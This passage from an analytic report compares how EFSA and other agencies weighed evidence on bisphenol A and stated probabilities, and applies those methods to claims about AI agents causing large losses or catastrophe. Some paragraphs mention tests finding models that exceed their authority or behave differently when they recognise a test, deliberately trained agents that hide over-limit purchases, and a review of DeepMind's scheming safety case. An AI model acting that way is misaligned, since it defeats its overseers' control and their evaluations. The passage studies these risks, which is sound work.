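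The columns match only roughly. OHAT's reviewers mostly assess harms other than cancer, and IARC calls the table's moderate human evidence "limited". The two schemes put the cases in a fairly similar order, but OHAT leaves more to the panel. IARC's rules specify the effect of strong mechanistic evidence on the category, while OHAT's reviewers decide whether it justifies a change.

Both schemes address whether a substance can cause harm but don't specify how much of it is unsafe, the question that divided European agencies over bisphenol A.

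### The bisphenol A dispute

Manufacturers use bisphenol A to make hard plastics and the linings of food cans, and small amounts get into food. Regulators set a tolerable daily intake, the amount a person can take in every day for life without appreciable risk. EFSA set it at 50,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight in 2006 and 4,000 in 2015. In April 2023, EFSA cut it to 0.2 nanograms, a 20,000-fold reduction. *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* (Leist, Buettner and colleagues, 2024) notes that official values since 2006 differ by a factor of 250,000, a gap that spans a considerable part of the range between highly toxic and relatively non-toxic substances.

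The new figure came from a study in which researchers gave bisphenol A to pregnant and nursing mice in their drinking water and examined the spleens of the offspring. The share of Th17 cells, a type of immune cell involved in inflammation, rose from about 1.2% in untreated female mice to 2.1% at the middle dose and 3.2% at the highest. Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues (2023), in *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, estimated the dose that raises this share by 40% and took the lower end of the confidence interval, 530 nanograms. They multiplied it by 0.0155 to convert it to a human dose, which gave 8.2 nanograms, and divided that by 50. The 50 combines default factors for differences between species and between people with an extra factor of 2. The panel added the extra factor because its experts put the probability that the lowest harmful dose was below 8.2 nanograms at 57–73%.

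The German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) rejected this figure and calculated its own from reduced sperm counts in rats. COT (2026), a statement by the UK's committee on the toxicity of chemicals in food and consumer products, compares the two derivations.

| Step | EFSA | BfR |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | More Th17 cells in mice | Lower sperm counts in rats |
| Starting dose, in nanograms per kg per day | 530 | 26,000 in one study, 50,000 in another |
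| Multiplier to convert to a human dose | 0.0155 | A range, mostly between 0.2 and 1.55 |
| Treatment of uncertainty | Divide by 50 | Combine ranges for each source of uncertainty and use the low end |
| Tolerable daily intake, in nanograms per kg | 0.2 | 200 |

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which has an interest in bisphenol A because it can leak from medicine packaging, also rejected EFSA's figure but did not calculate its own. EMA (2023), written jointly with EFSA, describes the disagreement. Neither agency disputed that Th17 cells had increased in the mice, but EMA wanted direct evidence that such an increase leads to disease. EFSA thought it enough that the evidence as a whole pointed to a causal link, since Th17 cells are involved in conditions such as psoriasis and asthma.

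A large American study found no harm to rats' immune systems at doses up to 25 million nanograms. EFSA replied that the study had not measured Th17 cells in mice. The reply is fair about the cells but weaker about disease, because the study had looked for more than 530 possible immune effects.

Critics also questioned the mouse study's reliability. BfR's *Bisphenol A in everyday products* points out that the mice lived in polycarbonate cages, which can release bisphenol A, so nobody knows what dose they received. Leist and colleagues add that the raw data were unavailable and that ordinary mouse feed usually contains soy compounds that can affect the same cells. Their further objection, that the result lacks independent confirmation, seems too harsh, because COT reviewed several studies and found clear evidence that bisphenol A increases Th17 cells, though not that the increase makes anyone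 ill.

The other large disagreement was over how to convert a mouse's dose into a human one. EFSA relied on a study that measured bisphenol A in the blood of mice for an hour after a single dose and, according to BfR, used only one or two animals. BfR used two studies that measured it over 24 hours, and believes that EFSA's choice of study alone made its limit 10 to 100 times too low.

A rough calculation shows how much each step contributed. If EFSA had kept its own method, including its multiplier of 0.1656 for rats, but started from the rat study with the 26,000-nanogram dose, the result would have been about 86 nanograms, fairly close to BfR's 200. If it had kept the mouse study but used BfR's multipliers, the result would have been between 2 and 16 nanograms. The choice of study and the conversion to humans therefore account for nearly all of the thousandfold gap, and the treatment of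 uncertainty for very little.

Most of the criticism was about Th17 cells, but dropping them would not have brought the limit close to 200 nanograms. Lambré and colleagues also found effects on ovaries, sperm and uric acid at doses no more than seven times higher. If they had used the lowest of those doses instead, the limit would have been at most about 1.4 nanograms. To get near 200, they would also have had to weigh those studies differently or change the conversion.

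The choice of limit had large practical consequences. BfR's estimate of adults' daily bisphenol A intake is around its own limit but hundreds of times EFSA's. The estimate, 130 to 410 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, is based on old data and excludes exposure from till receipts, which no longer contain bisphenol A. In December 2024 the EU adopted a ban on bisphenol A in materials that touch food, while the UK committee adopted BfR's limit. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)* argues that the weight of evidence clearly supports EFSA's 20,000-fold cut, and welcomes its use of independent research on early signs of disease.

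### Fixed rules or expert judgement

The best argument for fixed rules is that they make it harder to choose evidence to suit a conclusion. If a panel decides in advance which studies to include and how it will interpret each pattern of results, outsiders can check whether it kept to those rules. Expert judgement is harder to check. The US Food and Drug Administration examined four studies of bisphenol A and sperm that BfR had also considered. It gave more weight to two well-conducted studies that found no harm and saw no reason to change its position, while BfR based its limit on the two that found harm. COT thought the American review was clear and scientifically robust, and attributed the different conclusions to how the two agencies had weighed the evidence.

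But rules set in advance can also exclude evidence that matters. EFSA wrote a protocol for its bisphenol A review, consulted the public on it and then followed it, as advocates of rules recommend. With a few exceptions, the protocol limited the review to studies published between 2013 and October 2018. BfR, which drew on more than 600 studies from a 20-year period, criticised this restriction, and the UK committee agreed.

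Experienced scientists have often resisted using checklists to judge evidence. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill listed nine considerations for judging whether one thing causes another, such as the strength of the association and whether the cause came first. In *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020) stress that Hill did not intend them as "hard and fast rules". Leist and colleagues propose seven criteria for studies that set a safety limit, including a known mechanism and accessible raw data, but warn against automatically excluding a study that fails one or several of them.

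A reasonable compromise is to fix the search and the definitions in advance, then have experts make the final weighing and explain their reasoning. The definitions should include what would count as a causal link, since EFSA and EMA both required one but disagreed about what evidence was enough to show it. The protocol also needs to allow important evidence from outside its limits, with a published reason.

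EFSA is revising its weight-of-evidence guidance and a companion document on biological relevance, which covers when a change in the body counts as harmful. In September 2025, the agenda of EFSA's *Scientific Committee 127th Plenary meeting* (2025) included a plan to merge the two. By July 2026, the working group had recommended keeping them separate and was drafting the practical parts of each, according to EFSA's *Scientific Committee 131st Plenary meeting* (2026). Guidance on appraising individual studies was due for adoption that September. In January 2026, one of the European Commission's scientific committees updated its own advice in the *Memorandum on Weight of Evidence approach for Risk Assessment* (2026).

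### Lines of evidence for the agent-failure claim

People who assess AI also have to combine different kinds of evidence. The agent-failure claim has at least five lines of evidence. One comes from models that researchers have deliberately trained to show a fault, much as toxicologists use laboratory animals. Another comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

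| Line of evidence | Reliable for | Relevance to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Whether a particular loss happened, if someone investigated it | High for large losses, lower for small ones |
| Behavioural tests | How often one model breaks a rule in one setting | Moderate, because no real money is at stake |
| Models trained to show a fault | What the fault looks like and whether safeguards catch it | Low for how often the fault arises by itself |
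| Interpretability findings | Which internal processes accompany a behaviour in one model | Low alone, but they can make other lines more or less relevant |
| Theory | Which failures are worth looking for | Low for the size or date of a loss |

Incident reports resemble studies of exposed people. They are the only line of evidence about real firms and money, but companies have reasons not to disclose embarrassing losses, so the number of published cases is a minimum. A report is also weak evidence of the cause unless the investigator saw the agent's instructions and logs, because both are needed to tell whether the agent exceeded its authority or followed a badly written order.

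Models deliberately given a fault in training have the same limitation as some of the mice in the bisphenol A research. One study used mice prone to lupus, an autoimmune disease, and found that bisphenol A contributed to the disease. COT doubted that results from such animals carry over to people. Similarly, if researchers train an agent to hide purchases above its spending limit, they can learn whether the company's monitoring detects the purchases. They still won't know how often ordinary training produces such an agent, because they put the fault there themselves.

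Interpretability could help here as mechanistic evidence does in IARC's scheme. The trained model would become much more relevant if researchers found that the internal process driving its hidden purchases is also present in an agent on sale, and less relevant if that agent lacked the process. The Th17 dispute suggests some caution, though, because an internal signal is only an early sign, and an assessor needs evidence that it leads to the harmful action.

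Theory is the weakest line of evidence for this claim. There are plausible arguments that an agent pursuing a goal will tend to work around limits placed on it, but they don't give a date or a sum of money. Shimonovich and colleagues found that analogy and coherence with existing theory are of limited use for judging causes in epidemiology, and the same is probably true here.

Most of the five lines of evidence are not independent, so their agreement is less impressive than it would otherwise be. Behavioural tests, trained models and interpretability studies often involve the same few families of models, and the companies that sell those models do much of the work. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could distort the results of all three. Theory also influences which tests researchers write, so a test that finds what theory predicted is weaker confirmation than it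 seems. Hill gave considerable weight to similar results reached in quite different ways. By that standard, a well-investigated incident should add more support than another laboratory test of the same model.

The present lines of evidence agree on only part of what the claim requires. Tests have found models exceeding their authority, sometimes often, so an assessor can be fairly confident that agents are capable of it. This addresses the hazard, but the claim also depends on exposure, meaning how many agents can move or destroy more than $100 million without a person's approval, and on how often a firm's other checks would stop them. Evidence on exposure and checks would form complementary lines, but none of the five lines in the table provides it. An assessor with time to gather one more kind of evidence should ask banks and other large firms what their agents are allowed to do, instead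 of commissioning another behavioural test.

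## Putting a probability on the conclusion with EFSA's scale

After weighing the evidence, EFSA's assessors judge how probable it is that their conclusion is true. They can give a single figure or an approximate probability, such as 5–10%. A range means that their figure would fall within it if they took longer to work it out. Benford and colleagues provide the approximate probability scale to help with these judgements. The table shows it beside the IPCC's scale.

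| EFSA's term | EFSA's range | Nearest IPCC term | IPCC's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 99–100% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–99% | Extremely likely (optional) | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–90% | Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 10–33% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
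| Very unlikely | 5–10% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 1–5% | Extremely unlikely (optional) | 0–5% |
| Almost impossible | 0–1% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| *Wider option:* more likely than not | Above 50% | More likely than not (optional) | Above 50% |
| *Wider option:* inconclusive, cannot conclude or unknown | 0–100% | None | None |

The scale dates from 2018 and is still in force. *Work-programme Scientific Committee cross-cutting guidance revision/development 2025-2027* (Maurici, 2025) listed the guidance that EFSA was revising in October 2025, and did not include the uncertainty guidance. In July 2026, EFSA told its Scientific Committee that a preliminary review had found both the uncertainty guidance and the older guidance on obtaining expert judgements still valid. The final list of documents to revise is due in spring 2027.

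### Overlapping ranges and the missing confidence level

Unlike most of the IPCC's ranges, EFSA's nine ranges do not overlap. In an IPCC report, "likely" can describe an event with a 97% probability. EFSA used the IPCC's scale in its 2015 opinion on bisphenol A, and Benford and colleagues noticed that experts who chose "likely" were sometimes sure that the probability was below 90%. They could not express this with the IPCC's term, so EFSA put an upper limit on "likely".

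At the low end, the same change could mislead people who assess AI. If a panel calls the catastrophe claim "very unlikely" in the IPCC's sense, it puts the probability below 10%, and perhaps far below. In EFSA's sense, the same words mean the probability is at least 5%. A panel that switched from the IPCC's scale to EFSA's but kept its old wording could therefore report a much higher risk than it intended. If its members are sure only of an upper limit, they should write "below 10%".

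EFSA has no equivalent of the IPCC's separate confidence scale. Benford and colleagues instead suggest using a wider probability range when the evidence is weaker or the experts' knowledge is less relevant to the question. Some statisticians object to ranges because in traditional Bayesian theory a person's probability is a single number. Others have developed a theory of probability ranges, and EFSA's approach is compatible with it.

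Assessors may also give a wide range because a narrower one isn't needed. If a decision-maker only needs to know whether a probability is below 10%, assessors can stop once they are sure it is, even if their evidence would support a narrower range. A reader who sees "0–10%" can't tell whether the experts knew too little to narrow it down or had no need to. The IPCC's separate confidence level would make this clear. EFSA's assessors can do the same by adding a sentence on why they didn't narrow the range further.

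### Choosing a range

Assessors choose the range first and then add the word, because words are ambiguous. They should always print the range beside the word, as in "Likely (66–90% probability)", and should not use the scale's terms for any other range. If a single range would be too precise, they can choose several. They can also give their own range instead of using the scale, which Benford and colleagues prefer when experts are able to do it.

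Assessors who are very unsure can start with the whole scale, 0–100%, and strike out the parts they don't find credible. For the agent-failure claim, an assessor might strike out everything above 90%, because a loss of $100 million requires an agent with unusual powers and the failure of a firm's other checks. They might also strike out everything below 1%, because tests have found models exceeding their authority. That would leave 1–90%. This illustrative range is too wide to be much use, but it is a reasonable place to start discussing the evidence.

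If assessors can't rule out any part of the scale, they report that the question is "inconclusive". EFSA also uses this word when the law requires a yes or no and the evidence falls short of the certainty agreed beforehand. Assessors then report that they "cannot conclude", even if they think the answer is 90% likely to be yes. An AI regulator that sets such a threshold should therefore ask for the probability as well, so that it can tell whether its experts have no idea or are nearly sure.

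A report on a sheep disease shows why assessors might want to set their own probability range. Arnold, Ru and colleagues (2021), in *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring*, had to judge whether atypical scrapie, a brain disease, is contagious. They simulated outbreaks 10,000 times under each assumption and counted how often the result came close to the number of cases inspectors had found. This happened 1,578 times when they assumed the disease isn't contagious and 132 times when they assumed it is. Someone who had thought the two equally probable beforehand and trusted the simulation completely would now be about 92% sure that the disease isn't contagious.

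Arnold and colleagues concluded only that this was "more likely (subjective probability range 50–66%)". They had good reason to be cautious, because the simulation depended on uncertain assumptions and the monitoring was poor at detecting cases. The disease was also 1.56 times as common in flocks that had already had a case as in other flocks. Chance could explain that difference (the 95% interval was 0.96 to 2.51), but if anything it suggests that the disease spreads. None of the nine ranges matches their 50–66%, because "about as likely as not" extends down to 33% and "likely" starts at 66%.

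### Getting the judgement from experts

People often misjudge how uncertain they are, and overconfidence is common. EFSA therefore has several ways of obtaining a probability from experts, some of which do more than others to counter such biases.

In the quickest procedure, a working group discusses the evidence in an ordinary meeting and agrees on a range. A semi-formal procedure adds safeguards. Someone writes the exact question in advance, and the experts receive basic training in probability and have time to read the evidence. Each expert makes a judgement before the group does, and a neutral person runs the session without offering an opinion. Under either procedure, the assessors record who took part, the judgements and the reasons for them, but not who said what.

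Formal elicitation takes the most time. EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) is 278 pages long and gives detailed instructions for three methods. According to *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin, 2024), EFSA has since had its staff and outside experts trained in all three.

- **Sheffield method.** Each expert answers privately, and the group then discusses the answers and agrees on one. *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have chronic effects*, an EFSA report, describes how a facilitator explained the task to seven experts. They were not to average their answers or strike a compromise. They had to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after seeing the evidence and hearing the discussion. EFSA recommends no more than six to eight experts.
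- **Cooke's method.** The experts also answer "seed" questions to which the organisers know the answers. Those who do better on these questions have more influence on the final result.
- **Delphi method.** The experts answer a survey over several rounds and learn between rounds what the others said, so nobody can dominate a meeting.

Benford and colleagues advise using the quick methods first, to find out which uncertainties affect the conclusion most, and keeping formal elicitation for those.

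Many of the precautions in these methods are meant to prevent anchoring, which happens when someone settles on a first number and then doesn't move far enough from it. An expert who begins with a best guess of 10 will tend to choose limits close to 10, so the range comes out too narrow. *Update of the Scientific Opinion on the risks to plant health*, an EFSA opinion on the bacterium *Xylella fastidiosa*, which attacks plants, describes a remedy. The experts agreed on outer limits, between which they were 98% sure the true value lay, before anyone gave a central value. Starting with 0–100% and striking out parts of the scale probably helps in the same way.

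The 2014 guidance covers quantities but not yes-or-no questions. This gap matters for AI because the agent-failure claim and the catastrophe claim are both yes-or-no questions. Benford and colleagues think experts can adapt the guidance's methods, but they also recommend that EFSA write further guidance.

For the agent-failure claim, a facilitator could avoid this problem by asking experts to estimate a quantity, the largest single loss that an AI agent acting outside its instructions will cause in 2027. The experts would give lower and upper limits, a middle value and quartiles, and a statistician would fit a curve to their answers. If the experts thought there was a one-in-four chance that the largest loss would exceed $100 million (an illustrative figure), the claim would have a probability of 25%.

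This doesn't work for the catastrophe claim if the experts think it improbable. Their answers would mostly describe years with far fewer deaths, and the probability of more than 80 million deaths would depend on the far end of the fitted curve. The statistician's choice of curve could then affect that probability more than the experts' answers.

### Gaps that assessors cannot put into the probability

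Sometimes assessors know about a gap in the evidence but can't judge how much it matters. EFSA calls this an unquantified uncertainty. Assessors leave it out of the probability, describe it alongside the probability, and state what they have assumed about it. If they state no assumption, readers will probably think the gap makes no difference.

EFSA forbids assessors to call such a gap small, large, likely or negligible, and Benford and colleagues give a good reason for this. Assessors are supposed to leave something out of the probability only if they can't say, even roughly, how much it might change the conclusion. If they can say its effect is small, they have roughly judged its size and should include it. EFSA's *Reporting uncertainty analysis* tells assessors to explain where the gap arises, why it is hard to quantify, what might reduce it, and "how it affects the assessment (but not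 how much)".

Suppose a panel gives the agent-failure claim a probability of 10–33%. The panel's evidence comes mainly from tests, and it can't judge how differently agents behave when they recognise a test. It should write "10–33%, assuming that agents behave in use as they did in tests". It can add that agents might behave worse in use, but not that the difference is probably minor. If it believes the difference is probably minor, it should remove the assumption and widen the range a little, perhaps to 10–40%.

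Assessors could abuse this rule by moving the hardest part of a question into an assumption. A low probability for the catastrophe claim would be almost useless to a minister if assessors had assumed that people will always be able to shut down a dangerous AI system, because whether people can do so is much of what the minister wants to know. Benford and colleagues ask assessors to consider whether a conclusion with such a condition is worth giving or whether to report the question as inconclusive.

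No probability can account for problems that nobody has thought of. EFSA's assessors don't have to mention this in every report, because it is true of all science. Benford and colleagues suggest that decision-makers might allow for such unknown problems by treating new subjects, which clearly include AI agents, differently from those with a long history of research.

### The gelatine opinion

EFSA used the scale in an opinion on bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. The European Commission was considering whether to lift restrictions on gelatine and collagen made from the bones of cattle, sheep and goats, and wanted to know the risk if manufacturers could use all the bones, including skulls and spines, to which infected tissue may cling. *BSE risk posed by ruminant collagen and gelatine derived from bones* (Koutsoumanis, Allende and colleagues, 2024) gives the probability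 of "no new case of BSE in the cattle or small ruminant population" from eating such gelatine as "99%–100% (almost certain)".

This follows most of EFSA's rules. The conclusion is well-defined, and the probability range appears next to the verbal term. Koutsoumanis and colleagues also state that the conclusion depends on current knowledge, the present spread of the disease and present manufacturing practices, and they recommend reviewing it if any of these change. They extend it to collagen on the stated assumption that its manufacture removes about as much infectivity.

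Koutsoumanis and colleagues modelled what would happen if the bones of one infected animal went into a small batch of gelatine and other animals then ate the gelatine. The figure of 99–100% did not come straight from a calculation.

| Source of the infected bones | Animals that eat the gelatine | Model runs with less than one new case |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | Cattle | Up to 87% |
| Cow | Sheep and goats | Up to 96% |
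| Sheep | Cattle | Up to 7.9% |
| Sheep | Sheep and goats | Up to 25% |

The table is much less reassuring than "almost certain", particularly for infected sheep. But every run of the model started with an infected animal already in the batch, and several of the model's assumptions were deliberately pessimistic. The experts also knew that nobody was making gelatine from the bones of sheep or goats, and that there was no evidence of classical BSE circulating in those animals. They judged the whole chain of events, including the earlier steps that the model left out. AI assessors also need to judge the whole chain when a laboratory test starts by giving an AI system a harmful goal.

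In one place, the opinion seems to break EFSA's rule about gaps. BSE doesn't pass easily from cattle to people, but Koutsoumanis and colleagues write that this barrier "has not yet been quantified", so they estimate people's exposure rather than their risk of disease, as they had agreed with the Commission. Yet they call the barrier "substantial" and explain that infecting a person would take much more infectious material than infecting a cow. Since that is already a judgement about the barrier's size, by EFSA's own reasoning they could have given at least a rough probability, for instance that a person would need more than ten times the dose that infects a cow.

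### The lowest range and the catastrophe claim

EFSA's lowest range, "almost impossible", runs from 0 to 1%, so it covers both a risk of 1 in 101 and a risk of 1 in a billion. For many questions about food, the difference hardly matters because either risk may be low enough to ignore. It matters a great deal for the catastrophe claim, which concerns the deaths of more than 80 million people. Multiplying the deaths by the probability gives an expected toll of about 800,000 at 1 in 101 and less than a tenth of one death at 1 in a billion. Governments might spend heavily to prevent the first and nothing to prevent the second, but they couldn't tell the two apart from a report that used only EFSA's standard terms.

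The term "almost impossible" makes this worse. Benford and colleagues chose it to replace the IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely", which they thought sounded too strong for a probability of 1%, but it sounds at least as strong. Few people would board a plane with a 1 in 101 chance of crashing, or call the crash almost impossible.

EFSA's rules let assessors choose their own ranges, so a panel on AI could divide the lowest range into tenfold steps, such as 0.1–1%, 0.01–0.1% and below 0.01%, and drop the verbal term. It should do this before asking any expert for a judgement, because experts who see only the standard table may not consider probabilities below 1%.

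Finer ranges help only if experts can tell them apart. An engineer with decades of records can distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000. There are no such records for the catastrophe claim, so an expert may be able to say only that the probability is below 1%. The panel should then report "below 1%" and explain that this is an upper limit, which decision-makers shouldn't treat as close to zero or as an estimate of 1%.

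### False precision and experts who disagree

Many scientists dislike giving a probability when they have little data, because a number looks more exact than their knowledge. EFSA's experts met this objection often enough that they published replies to it. They advise assessors to give a wider range if a figure seems too precise. They also note that even good data require judgement, since someone has to decide which data to use and how to analyse them.

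Some scholars go further and follow the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. Benford and colleagues reply that Knight himself was willing to call such uncertainty "subjective probability". This may justify using a number, but it doesn't show that the number is reliable.

The catastrophe claim is a hard test for these replies because experts on AI disagree so much about loss of control. Suppose one expert puts the claim's probability at 0.01% and another at 20%. The ordinary average is about 10%. The geometric mean, which some statisticians prefer for numbers that differ by large factors, is about 0.45%. Publishing either figure alone would give false precision, because the choice of formula changes the answer by a factor of more than 20.

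EFSA's method allows a range instead of a single figure. Benford and colleagues warn that a consensus should not be a compromise, and that any disagreement left after discussion is part of the uncertainty. The panel could report 0.01–20%, and members who can't accept that could publish a minority opinion. Such a range avoids false precision and shows that the two experts' estimates differ by a factor of 2,000, which a verbal statement could hide.

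Benford and colleagues' argument that elicitation methods counter experts' biases is less convincing. Weighting experts by their answers to seed questions makes sense if those questions resemble the real one. For the catastrophe claim, organisers could ask about next year's benchmark scores or losses from cybercrime, but an expert who predicts those well may still be badly wrong about mass deaths. The Sheffield method relies on discussion to move experts towards agreement, which works best when they disagree because they know different facts. Experts who have read the same papers and disagree about theory may disagree just as much after the discussion.

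EFSA's replies address the charge of false precision, but they can't make a very wide range useful. If a government would act at 1% and not at 0.1%, it can't decide what to do from a range of 0.01–20%. In that case, the panel should publish each expert's estimate and main reasons, without names, alongside the range. The minister could then see whether eleven of twelve experts are below 0.1% or the panel is evenly split, which the range alone doesn't show. The reasons may also show that some experts were answering different questions, for instance because one had assumed that governments would intervene and another had not.

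## Combining probability bounds by calculation

Experts often know the parts of a question better than the whole. A chemist may know how much of a contaminant a food contains, and a nutritionist may know how much of that food people eat, but neither could easily judge how much of the contaminant people consume. Assessors can ask about each part separately and combine the answers by calculation. Probability bounds analysis, one of EFSA's simplest methods for this, needs only a limit on each probability, such as "below 10%".

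In an example from Benford and colleagues, intake is concentration multiplied by consumption. Suppose experts put the probability that the concentration exceeds 10 mg/kg at less than 10%, and the probability that consumption exceeds 0.2 kg a day at less than 5%. Since 10 times 0.2 is 2, the probability that intake exceeds 2 mg a day is less than 15%.

Intake can exceed 2 mg only if the concentration, the consumption or both exceed their stated values. The probability that at least one does is greatest if they never do so together, when it is 10% plus 5%, or 15%. It would be 14.5% if the two were independent, and 10% if consumption were high only when the concentration was also high.

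The limit of 15% therefore holds whatever the dependence between the two uncertainties. Benford and colleagues call uncertainties dependent if learning more about one would change the assessors' uncertainty about the other. For example, better data on one chemical's toxicity may also reduce assessors' uncertainty about a closely related chemical. The limit is useful because assessors often suspect dependence but cannot measure it.

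The method also works with more inputs, including ones that lower the result as they increase. Benford and colleagues apply it to one-year-olds eating chocolate made with milk powder that contains the toxic chemical melamine. The dose per kilogram of body weight depends on the concentration in the powder, the share of powder in the chocolate, the amount eaten and the child's weight. A lighter child gets a larger dose, so the experts put an upper limit on the probability that the child weighs less than 5.6 kg. The limits for the four inputs are 3.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 2%, which add up to 10%, so the probability that the worst-case dose exceeds 18.8 mg/kg a day is below 10%. Experts can do this calculation without a simulation or a statistician.

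### The rules for "and" and "or"

The same reasoning works for yes-or-no questions. George Boole studied such limits in 1854 and Maurice Fréchet developed them in 1935, and the rules are now called the Fréchet bounds. In the table, p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of n statements.

| The conclusion is true if | Lowest possible probability | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every statement is true ("and") | p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1), or 0 if this is negative | The smallest of p₁ to pₙ |
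| At least one statement is true ("or") | The largest of p₁ to pₙ | p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ, or 100% if this is greater |

A conclusion that needs every statement to be true can't be more probable than the least probable statement. Its probability is at least 100% minus the sum of the probabilities that each statement is false. For example, if two statements each have a 90% probability of being true, each has a 10% probability of being false, so both are true with a probability of at least 80%. If the inputs are ranges, assessors calculate the lowest possible result from the lower ends and the highest from the upper ends.

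Narrowing these limits requires knowing more than the separate probabilities. *On Selecting a Conjunction Operation in Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2016) points out that any value between the two limits for "and" is possible, depending on how the statements are related.

*Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (Salako, 2025) extends the rules to conclusions that require at least a certain number of the statements to be true. Suppose a company has three safeguards against an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, and a large loss requires at least two of them to fail. If their illustrative probabilities of failure are 5%, 10% and 20%, the paper's formula gives an upper limit of 15% for the probability of the loss. The limit is the sum of 5% and 10% because any two failures must include at least one of the two better safeguards. If the safeguards failed independently, the probability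 would be 3.3%.

### A three-step chain to disaster

A nuclear war that starts with a false alarm is one of the many ways the catastrophe claim could come true. Suppose a panel considers one nuclear-armed state and gives these illustrative ranges for the years before 2036.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The state relies on an AI system to detect incoming missiles | 10–33% |
| Its warning system reports a large attack that isn't happening | 33–66% |
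| Its human checks are too weak to catch such a report before a launch | 5–10% |

Suppose also that this route leads to disaster if and only if all three statements are true. If the panel assumes nothing about dependence, the "and" rule gives 0–10%. If it assumes the statements are independent, it can multiply their probabilities. The lower ends give 0.10 × 0.33 × 0.05, or about 0.17%, and the upper ends give 0.33 × 0.66 × 0.10, or about 2.2%.

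The wider range allows for some plausible connections between the steps. A government that trusts a machine to spot missiles may employ fewer officers to check its reports. If human checks were weak only where the other two steps also happened, the probability of all three could be as high as 10%. But a government might adopt AI only after strengthening its human checks, and the probability could then be close to zero.

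Engineers have wrongly assumed independence in much simpler systems. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) discusses a pressure tank's fault tree, a diagram of how failures of the parts combine into failure of the whole. The original analysis assumed that the parts failed independently. A later analysis allowed for dependence and uncertain failure rates, and showed that the original had underestimated the probability of failure.

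Multiplying also makes it easy to get a low figure by adding steps. Someone can split one step into three, give each part a moderate probability and multiply them, and the disaster will look less likely even though there is no new evidence. The upper Fréchet limit is harder to manipulate this way, because an extra step lowers it only if that step is less probable than all the others.

### Conditional judgements

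Multiplying the ranges is valid even if the steps depend on each other, provided each range after the first is conditional on the earlier steps. The second range would have to be for the probability that the AI makes a false report if the state relies on it, and the third for the probability that human checks are too weak if both of these happen.

If the panel meant its ranges in this way, 0.17–2.2% is correct. But if its 5–10% described human checks in general, the panel might give 20–40% for a state that had come to depend on AI and had just received a false report. The result would then be 0.66–8.7%, about four times as high.

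Experts can easily fail to give conditional judgements, partly because facilitators often don't ask for them. If a facilitator asks how likely the human checks are to fail, experts will probably think of how the checks they know work when the earlier steps haven't happened.

Even a well-worded question is hard to answer, because the earlier steps imply other changes. If a government has handed missile warning to AI, its rivals may have done so too, and everyone may have less time to decide. The experts on each step may also come from different fields, so a specialist in military command may imagine a crude false alarm from a faulty sensor, when an AI system might produce a detailed and convincing report.

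A facilitator can help by describing the whole situation, in which the state has relied on AI for three years and the system has just reported 200 missiles when there are none. Benford and colleagues also suggest judging dependent questions together. The panel could give one probability that the system makes a false report and the human checks are too weak to catch it. For more complicated dependence, they advise consulting a specialist.

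### When a wide range is enough

If the experts' limits are right and the parts combine as assumed, the calculated limit is right too. Benford and colleagues acknowledge that it may be much higher than a more refined analysis would give, but point out that it can still be enough for a decision.

In the three-safeguard example, a regulator willing to tolerate a 20% probability of a large loss could decide from the 15% limit alone, without studying how the safeguards are related. A regulator willing to tolerate only 5% couldn't, because the true figure might be 3.3% or 15%. That regulator would benefit from finding out whether one fault, such as a stolen administrator's password, could disable several safeguards at once.

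A tolerable level for the catastrophe claim would presumably be far below 10%, so a range of 0–10% is little help to a minister. To get the upper limit below 0.1% without assuming anything about dependence, assessors would need to find one necessary step with a probability below 0.1%. Few steps in such a chain are that well understood. Still, this suggests researchers should look for a single barrier they can show to be very strong, rather than several moderate ones that might fail together.

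### Missing pathways and doubt about the chain

Benford and colleagues expect that assessors will nearly always have further uncertainties to add after the calculation, including doubts about the model's structure.

The more obvious omission is other routes to the same disaster. The catastrophe claim would also be true if an AI-assisted pandemic killed enough people, or if a different state launched the missiles. Suppose, for illustration, that the panel judges the combined probability of all other routes to be 1–5%. Applying the "or" rule to this range and the 0–10% for the false-alarm route gives 1–15%.

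The chain itself may also be wrong. All three steps could happen without causing a disaster as large as the one in the claim, for example if the state launched only a few missiles. The true probability would then be lower than the calculated one. A more worrying mistake is to treat a step as necessary when the disaster could happen without it, because the disaster's probability could then exceed the upper limit for "and".

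*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found a mistake of this kind in a real AI safety argument. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. It reasoned that severe harm would require both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of the model's own situation, and tests suggested that the model lacked these. The review easily found cases of severe harm without stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

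Both cases show that one bad change can do enormous damage if ordinary checks miss it, though neither involved a scheming AI. So even a very low probability that a model has top human-level stealth does not put an upper limit on the probability that it causes severe harm.

Benford and colleagues offer two ways to include such doubts. Assessors can revise the calculated range by judgement, which is quick but exposes them to anchoring, so they should first discuss what might justify a larger change. The more rigorous way is to give the remaining doubts their own probability and combine it with the first result by calculation. Assessors only have to consider how far the true answer might differ from the calculated one, without describing every alternative model.

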